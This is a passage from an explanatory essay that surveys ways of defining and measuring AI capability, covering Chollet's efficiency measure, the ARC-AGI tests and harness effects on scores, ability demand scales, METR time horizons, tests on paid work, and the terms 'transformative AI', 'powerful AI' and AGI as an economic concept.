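Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if intelligence matters morally for its own sake, a machine could deserve moral concern even if its intelligence were nothing like ours. They add that if intelligence matters only because it usually accompanies something else, such as sentience or membership of a moral community, a strange mind might have one without the other. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) similarly imagines an AI that is clearly aware of its surroundings but can't feel emotion or suffer.

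In that case, neither a machine's ability to prove a theorem nor its failure to count the letters in a word would be evidence about whether it could be hurt. The report on octopuses looked directly for signs of sentience in their behaviour and nervous systems. Behavioural signs are much harder to interpret in a machine trained on human descriptions of pain, because it can produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything.

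## Measuring how fast a system learns instead of what it can already do

Most tests of AI measure skills, such as proving theorems or counting letters. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that no skill shows intelligence by itself, because a developer can produce it by writing knowledge of the task into the program, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by supplying enough practice. Chollet imagines a table that stores a good move for each of a vast number of situations in a video game. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored one and uses that move. With unlimited practice data, the table could master the game, but it would be useless for anything else.

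OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, came fairly close to this. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. After OpenAI opened it to the public, players who weren't champions within days found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess, and someone who learned it could have learned other things. A chess program may not have learned anything. Chollet uses this to answer the complaint that critics move the goalposts whenever a machine masters a new task. He thinks the critics are right to do so, because the intelligence belonged to the researchers who wrote the program. His argument is convincing for Deep Blue, but less so for a program that learns most of its strategy.

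### Counting the cost of a skill

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. In simplified form, each task adds this much to a system's score:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are the part of the solution that the system contained before it started. Experience is the relevant new information it received during practice. Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that neither priors nor experience supplied. Chollet measures all three against the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough, using Kolmogorov complexity as Legg and Hutter did. The full formula also averages over tasks and over the ways training could go, and gives more weight to tasks that people value more.

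Suppose three programs end up equally good at an unfamiliar card game.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Pre-programmed player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Score | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

A test of skill would give all three the same mark. On Chollet's measure, the fast learner scores twice as much as the slow one, because the slow one needed to see the same lessons many times and he counts each repetition as experience until the learner has absorbed the lesson. The pre-programmed player scores zero because it had nothing left to work out. A program that had already practised on every hand it would later receive would also score zero.

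Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system. Chollet's practical advice is to choose a level of skill and compare how much practice systems with similar starting knowledge need to reach it.

Knowledge is also hard to separate from the ability to learn. Chollet doesn't want to penalize a system for good learning strategies, since he is trying to measure those, but he admits that the line is subjective. Someone who picks up a new board game in ten minutes may be a fast learner or may just know a lot of board games.

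*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that everything people mean by "intelligence" comes down to acquiring skills efficiently. An elderly judge may be slow to learn a new phone and still decide difficult cases better than any colleague. Chollet offers his definition as a useful one for researchers who want to build flexible machines, not as the only correct one.

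### Why Chollet keeps humans as the reference

Chollet's measure needs a set of tasks, and he accepts that any choice of tasks is subjective. He chooses tasks that matter to people because he thinks researchers can't yet meaningfully assess any others. He calls a human-centred frame of reference "necessary", explicitly disagreeing with Legg and Hutter. "Necessary" seems too strong, since Legg and Veness tested agents on randomly generated programs. But they had to judge their test partly by whether it ranked the agents in the order people expected.

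Keeping humans as the reference makes a fair comparison difficult, because people are born with some knowledge. They can find nearly the shortest route through a few points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. An inborn sense of space apparently helps with the first task but not the second. A machine without that sense would be at a disadvantage on the first task, however well it learned, and a machine with a built-in route planner would have an unfair advantage on both.

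Chollet's solution is to use only tasks that require what infants seem to know already. He takes the list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist, and affect each other by contact.
- Some things are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances and directions, and things can be inside or outside other things.

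This rules out language, arrows, and pictures of cats. Psychologists haven't settled exactly what infants know, so Chollet expects the list to change.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's paper introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. A typical task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". In one task, a red shape moves until it touches a blue shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new "before" grid. Every task has a different rule, which is meant to make practice useless.

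People found these puzzles easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Most AI approaches stayed below 20% for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Models that reason at length before answering then made rapid progress. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that need several steps and take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%. By November 2026, the results table kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

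Part of this improvement may come from practice data. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's own paper, describes a puzzle given to Google's Gemini 3 as a grid of numbers. In its reasoning, the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although nobody had told it which colours the numbers stood for or that the puzzle came from ARC-AGI. It had presumably seen many such puzzles in training. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. Keeping the real test puzzles secret offers little protection against this kind of practice if they resemble the public ones.

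ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys and sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough for the player to learn the basics, and later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. The foundation published only 25 of the games and made the private ones harder and deliberately different.

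The score for a level depends on the number of actions the player takes:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)².

If the human figure is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A level that the AI doesn't finish scores zero, later levels count for more, and beating the human figure earns a small bonus. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking doesn't lower the score, so an AI can reason for an hour before pressing a key and lose no marks.

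The human figures come from members of the public who visited a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, without practice. The baseline was originally the second-best player's result on each level, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that it would change to the median, partly because one lucky early choice could produce an unbeatable score.

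This is the median of the people who finished the level, not of everyone who tried it. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people solved each one. On the public games, only 145 of 342 attempts reached the end. All ten people who played one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

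In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 called the contrast between 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the testers had chosen their methods to get a striking result. The criticism of the 100% is fair, because the testers rejected games that too few people could solve and then based the human score on the players who succeeded. But a typical person would still have done far better than the best AI of March 2026, which scored 0.5%.

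### Two scores for one model

By September, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher, but the result depended heavily on the testing software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
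| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the run that scored 98.6%, Astra used on average about half as many actions per level as the median human. Once the best models had worked out a game's rules, they generally played about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won.

Newer models have done as well or nearly as well. ARC Prize's table for November lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 also needed the special software for its perfect score.

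The two kinds of software differ in what they let the model remember. With the standard version, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other version keeps Astra's private reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and, in long games, the oldest moves too. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

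This kind of help seems legitimate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test, but not software built to beat it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such software to get GPT-5.6 Sol to 95.35% on the public games without changing the model. The software had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. Some of the credit for that score belongs to the people who thought of the method. Such methods also may not transfer to other games. With software from a team at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another.

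The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did much better with its reasoning preserved and the effort set to none than with the standard software and maximum effort. So the speed of learning depends on memory as well as the trained network, because a system that forgets what it has worked out has to work it out again. The 99.9% is the better guide to how fast the system that customers can use will learn, and the 62.7% measures how well Astra does with only its own notes.

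The gap also shows that a low score can mislead. When ARC Prize published its human results, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." That conclusion may well have been right, but part of the difference between people and at least one later model came from the testing software.

A high score can mislead too. ARC Prize doesn't treat a perfect result as proof of AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. More importantly, the score counts only the actions taken in the game, while Chollet's formula also counts everything relevant that the system knew beforehand. The private games make it unlikely that Astra had practised on near-copies, but outsiders can't tell how much its training helped.

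Counting actions also leaves out the computing power, time, energy and risk involved in learning, which Chollet's paper mentions. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus a small bonus for each win. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns that using fewer actions isn't always a sign of better reasoning. For example, a careful player who tests every key before risking a life will use more actions than one who guesses correctly.

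### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues also want to measure how quickly a system learns new tasks instead of what it can already do. They would apply this measure to Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), their replacement for AGI. SAI is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They consider Chollet's definition the closest to their own, but object to his using humans as the benchmark.

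Chollet's measure also penalizes prior knowledge, which the SAI metric doesn't. Suppose one system has read every medical textbook and learns to recognize a new disease in an hour, while another has read none and takes a day. The first scores higher on the SAI metric because it is faster. The second might score higher on Chollet's measure because it started with so little knowledge. A hospital should prefer the first system, but a researcher who wants to know which learns better has reason to prefer Chollet's measure.

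The definition of SAI includes tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues don't define. They suggest that it could mean economic value or whatever society agrees on, and say that the choice hardly affects their argument. But it would affect how an actual system is judged. For example, a cure for a disease that affects only very poor people has little market value, but most people would call it extremely useful.

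Although its proponents criticise human-centred definitions, SAI still compares machines with humans, so it has the same problem of choosing which humans to test. It also sets a higher standard than most definitions of AGI, which require a machine only to match people.

Goldfeder and colleagues don't supply a benchmark either. They dismiss long checklists of skills because the list would never end, and argue that speed of adaptation is easier to measure. But a tester would still have to choose a sample of tasks and a level of skill to reach, then decide whether to count hours, examples or actions. ARC-AGI-3 specifies all of this for one kind of task, but it scores AI against people, which is the practice Goldfeder and colleagues reject.

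### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best systems to be specialists. One of their reasons is negative transfer, which happens when learning one task makes a system worse at another. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network. If one task requires raising a number and another requires lowering it, training on each undoes some of the progress on the other. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind designed to predict protein shapes. They think an AI that had to fold both proteins and laundry would probably be worse at each than a system built for that job.

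This seems to conflict with their definition, which asks for AI that can learn any task humans can do. The two are compatible if a broad learner produces narrow specialists, as a medical school trains both surgeons and psychiatrists. Chollet makes a similar distinction between an intelligent system and the "skill programs" it generates. But a learner that could produce a specialist for any human task would have the breadth most people mean by "general", even if none of the specialists did.

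Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that one system might match the specialists if it became specialized internally, for example by sending different questions to different parts of its network. This makes their prediction hard to test, because they could describe any successful general-purpose model as a collection of specialists. The human brain also has specialized regions, yet a person can do many things.

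General-purpose models have become very good at specialist work. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model achieved a near-perfect score on FrontierMath and set records in cybersecurity and computer use. If negative transfer were a severe problem across these fields, one model would be unlikely to lead in so many of them. But mathematics and programming both reward careful reasoning, so training in one may help with the other, while tasks such as predicting protein structures and folding laundry probably have less in common.

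The ARC competitions allow a rough comparison between general-purpose models and systems built for a particular test. Faisal reports that the best contest entries in 2026 scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, scored 95.8% and 100%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the contestants took a different private version of each test and had limited computing power. Goldfeder and colleagues' argument is about what a system can do with limited resources, so a specialist that scored slightly lower with a small fraction of the resources would support it.

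## Capability profiles, task difficulty scales and time horizons

A hospital choosing between a general-purpose model and a specialist needs to know which will succeed at the hospital's tasks. A benchmark average is a poor guide, because it depends on how many hard questions the benchmark contains. Some researchers instead describe a system by the difficulty of the tasks it can do, without deciding whether it is above or below the human level.

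### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, begin by rating each test question, rather than each model, from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. For example, suppose Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look for it may be level 4 for working out what other people think and level 0 for arithmetic.

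The team, which includes Hernández-Orallo, left out working memory and processing speed because it doesn't consider them very informative about machines. Hendrycks and colleagues give each a tenth of the marks in their test for AGI.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five members of the team rated a sample of 900 and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

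The team then tested 15 language models. For each ability, they used only questions that demanded at least as much of that ability as of any other, so a failure probably came from a lack of that ability. They plotted the model's success rate at each level, fitted an S-shaped curve, and defined the model's ability as the level where the curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, so it will usually succeed on a level-3 question and fail on more than half of those at level 5.

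Llama got 62% of these science questions right. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 question would lower its average to below 40%, but wouldn't change its success rate at each level or the figure of 4.3. Unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that figure also doesn't depend on how other models perform.

A profile of all 18 abilities can also show where a model's strengths come from. Larger models scored higher on knowledge, while models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic and at identifying relevant information. They also did better at understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested this.

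Benchmarks have profiles too, and some don't match what the benchmarks are supposed to test. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also demands a good deal of several other abilities. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes the version published in *Nature*, reports that a single model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second demands much more. People who disagree about whether models can reason may just be looking at different tests.

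### What a level means

Zhou and colleagues define a question's level by how few people could answer it. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l.

| Level | People who can answer | Rough equivalent for knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly everyone | Elementary school |
| 2 | 1 in 10 | Middle school |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | High school |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | Undergraduate degree |
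| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | Graduate degree |

Llama's score of 4.3 therefore means that it has an even chance of correctly answering science questions that about one person in 2,000 could answer. This result doesn't require comparing the model with a person, but the scale itself is still based on human performance.

Those marks are approximate. The team based the rule on education statistics and extended it to the other scales, which is much cheaper than giving every question to 10,000 people. Some of the numbers look too low, since far more than one adult in 100 has finished high school, although many have forgotten the chemistry they learned there. How many people can answer a question also depends on who is asked. For example, a question about the rules of cricket is easy for most people in Mumbai but hard for most people in Minnesota. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi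 and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that every list of abilities is "culture-laden".

The scales have no upper limit, and the team proposes a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10. But at level 11, only one person in ten billion could answer, and fewer than ten billion people are alive. Extending the scales that far would require a definition of difficulty that doesn't depend on how many people can answer.

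### Predicting success on new questions

A good description of a system should help people predict what it will do next. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a program that used a numerical summary of the words in the question, and with a small Llama model trained on the full text of the questions.

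The table shows how often each program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the better ones.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
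| Summary of words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the ratings were no better than the trained Llama model's. But training took four seconds on a laptop chip, not counting the time GPT-4o spent rating the questions, while Llama took 300 hours on a specialist processor. The ratings gave better predictions on unfamiliar material. On new benchmarks, the predicted chances of success were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for Llama.

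Microsoft describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o, which may confuse two measures. In the 2025 version, the method scored 0.88 for GPT-4o on the measure in the table, rather than on accuracy, and only for familiar tasks. It scored 0.85 for new tasks and 0.83 for new benchmarks. High accuracy is also easier to achieve than it sounds. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have been 84% accurate without distinguishing hard questions from easy ones.

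For o1, the ratings scored only 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which left too few failures by the best models to learn from. All 15 models are now old, and current ones would presumably fail even less often. GPT-4o was also the most predictable model, so its ratings may partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o. But the predictions for Llama-3.1-405B were almost as good, so this can't be the whole explanation.

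### Measuring difficulty in hours

One of the 18 scales, volume, rises with the time a competent person would need. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, uses human working time as its whole measure of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average.
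2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. The AI attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the length of the task. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the AI's time horizon.

The curve has the formula

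ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. α is higher for more capable systems, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose α is 4.2 and β is 0.6. The right-hand side is zero, and p is therefore 50%, when log₂ t is 7, which makes the horizon 128 minutes. For tasks twice as long, the chance of success falls to about 35%. For an 80% chance, the tasks can be only about 26 minutes long.

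GPT-5's measured horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work unsupervised, and AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than people do. GPT-5's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

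*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's figures for November. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

### Human time without a human level

No point on this scale marks the human level, because people can work on one project for years and also fail at some of METR's shorter tasks. An AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of anyone's job.

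The scale still depends on which people METR times. They are new to each task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Suppose an employee who knows the software can fix a fault in one hour and a contractor needs five. An AI that succeeds at half of such repairs has a five-hour horizon if the contractor is timed and a one-hour horizon if the employee is.

METR also ignores the times of people who fail, so a task can count as short even if most people who try it fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that taking failures into account lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as two people's times usually differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

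The doubling time is much more reliable, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because if every task really took people twice as long, every horizon would double but the growth rate would stay the same. But if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones, the growth rate could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

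### Why tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty

The time a task takes a person measures its difficulty for a machine only to the extent that tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. Someone might need 20 minutes to combine facts from three manuals and the same time to straighten the boxes in a diagram, but for a language model the first task may be trivial and the second hard.

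Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. Overall, tasks that took people longer were also harder for the AIs. But between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

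They also found that an AI's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time. If the task's length alone determined the AI's chance of success and each attempt were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Something other than length often determines in advance whether a particular AI will succeed at a particular task, as in GPT-5's three groups.

METR's chart may still get the ranking of AIs and the overall trend in progress right, even where the minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability without converting it into minutes, and their results, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's.

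Human time predicts machine difficulty less well for some other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. The trends were similar, but the horizons differed greatly. For questions about videos, human time did not predict well whether an AI would succeed, and Nguyen and Fithian cite later work that found the same for a broad range of paid tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a ten-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of a few minutes in another kind of work.

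### Why measurement is getting harder

Most of METR's tasks are now too easy for the best models. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there were few very long tasks, and that METR had more often estimated than measured how long they take humans. In May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

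Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Timing two people on every task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow in that time from 27 hours to 54, which is longer than any of the new tasks.

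More money won't solve the problem that some tasks can't be scored by a program. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results are useful but hard to convert into hours, because a time horizon requires a clear distinction between success and failure.

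### Tests on paid work

A more direct approach is to give AI work that people are paid to do and judge whether the result is good enough. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing and law. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks and completed them. Others from the same occupation compared the professional's work with a model's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons.

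The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced a month later, tests AI systems on 240 whole freelance projects, such as animations and building designs. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects.

These results are more than a year old and don't show what current models can do. But the gap between them is still instructive, because both tests compared AI with paid professionals at about the same time. Each GDPval task is one well-specified piece of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, while a freelance project may take days and require several kinds of file that have to fit together. "As good as a professional" can therefore mean very different things, depending on how someone divides a job into tasks.

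None of the models in Hong's more recent tests met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, but all the tasks came from one research organization. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data on AI use at OpenAI and Google with the time horizons predicted from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

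Some of this gap may come from the prediction, since Naam compares the companies' figures with predicted horizons rather than ones METR measured. But METR would expect a large gap anyway. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. METR has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks only whether it works. The companies' staff also know their own projects, so a piece of work takes them less time than it would take METR's newcomers.

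### Choosing a measure

The hospital would learn most from demand ratings, because there is evidence that they help predict performance on individual questions from benchmarks the predictor had never seen. A time horizon is a reasonable guide to new software tasks but is little help in predicting how well a model would read an X-ray. A test on paid work can be an excellent guide to very similar work. If a model has handled 500 of the hospital's referral letters well, it will probably handle the next one well too, but this gives no principled way to predict how well it would plan a ward's shifts.

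None of the three is well suited to abilities that no human has. A task that nobody can finish has no human completion time, though METR could ask an expert to guess one, and it has no freelance price. Demand scales are more flexible, because researchers can add new ones. The *ADELE technical blog* suggests that the underlying abilities may be common to humans, animals and machines. But a new scale's levels can't be based on how many people succeed if nobody can. A scale for working out passwords from the sound of typing, which computers can do and people can't, would need levels based on something else, such as background noise. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by estimating difficulty from the machines' results, but its units have no meaning outside the index.

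Non-specialists will find results on paid work the easiest to understand, such as a client rejecting 39 projects out of 40. "Llama has a natural-science ability of 4.3" needs a page of explanation, and it is one of 18 such scores. The percentiles in Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles would be easier to read, but the human sample they require has not yet been tested.

People often misread time horizons. They may take a horizon of 27 hours to mean that a model can work alone for that long, assume that it applies to every kind of work, or treat each doubling as an equal step in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much, because a small change in score can reflect a large change in what a model can do, or the reverse. For example, in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes,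 a model's horizon could grow from 4 minutes to 15, almost two doublings, while the model hardly improved.

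## Describing AI by its effects on the world

A government that fears mass unemployment cares more about how many people will lose their jobs than about a model's time horizon. Some researchers therefore define a kind of AI by the effects it would have on the world, or by the specific capabilities it would need to produce them, which lets them leave open what intelligence is.

### Transformative AI

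In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that wanted to know how many people AI might affect and how deeply. For that purpose, it didn't matter whether a machine was conscious or could do everything a person can.

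"Transformative AI" is a broader term than AGI. A system that read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could speed up science enormously and still be useless at most other jobs. Karnofsky wanted to include such systems partly because their risks and benefits might differ from those of a superintelligence. He also forecast that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and this forecast relied on there being many routes to it.

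Because the comparison with the industrial revolution leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. Any one of three things would satisfy it:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without help, in developing a technology that people later credit with causing such a change.
- AI that could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
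- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-based technology that itself became the main cause of such a change.

The test based on jobs and wages is the most precise, although its two criteria can give different results. If eight workers earn $1 an hour and two earn $10, a machine that can replace only the two highest earners covers 71% of the wages but 20% of the jobs. Karnofsky would count it, because meeting either criterion is enough.

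Nobody can apply the other two tests until long after a technology appears. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, but no one could have credited steam power with an industrial revolution until that revolution had happened.

People also use "transformative AI" for changes of very different sizes. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) pointed out that some writers meant a change like the one electricity caused, while others meant something much more drastic. Open Philanthropy published a note to stress the "extremely large magnitude" of the change it meant. The term is therefore about as vague as "AGI". This vagueness matters less to a funder deciding whether AI deserves its attention than to anyone who needs to know whether the transformation has started.

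### Powerful AI

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defined in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, he wanted to avoid the "sci-fi baggage and hype" of terms such as AGI. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner at biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing, and that can act on the internet, direct experiments and give instructions to people. He adds, as quoted in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*, that the computers that trained the system can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

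Most definitions of AGI leave out how many copies of a system can run and how fast they work, though both matter a great deal to its effects on the world. A million copies working at ten times human speed could do as much as ten million people, provided the work can be divided up and done on a computer. More or faster copies can't speed up some work, such as a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years.

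Powerful AI is still defined by a very high human standard, so it doesn't avoid the problem of choosing which humans to compare. Its advantage over transformative AI is that testers could check most of Amodei's list of criteria before the system had changed anything. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeated his 2024 definition word for word instead of adjusting it to newer models. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he thought such systems might arrive within one to two years, so by early 2028 people will be able to check that forecast against a list he wrote well before making it.

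### AGI as an economic term

AGI might make sense in economics even if it doesn't in psychology or computer science. Wood, natural gas and uranium are all fuels, because people can generate electricity from them. They have little else in common, and no chemist would look for a property that makes all three fuels. Similarly, "AGI" could mean any machine that can replace people in most jobs, however it works. Someone could then agree with Gopnik that there is no such thing as general intelligence and still sensibly ask when AGI will arrive.

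The idea is old. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that in 1965 Herbert Simon expected computers to be able to substitute for any human function in an organization, and that he discussed this purely in economic terms. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI economically, referring to "economically valuable work".

This seems a good defence of the concept, but an economic definition needs to specify the date of the work it covers. Two hundred years ago most people worked on farms. Machines now do most of that work in rich countries, yet nobody says that tractors outperform humans at most economically valuable work, because the humans moved to other jobs and food became cheap. If this continues, AI could take over one occupation after another without ever doing most of the work that is valuable at the time. Karnofsky avoided this problem by specifying the jobs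 of 2016, but the charter doesn't give a date.

An economic definition also requires economic evidence. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI's launch materials for Astra left out GDPval, the company's own test on paid work. The omission makes the announcement hard to assess by OpenAI's own definition, though it doesn't show that Astra did badly. Siegler (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI has become a marketing term.

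### Capability, diffusion and power

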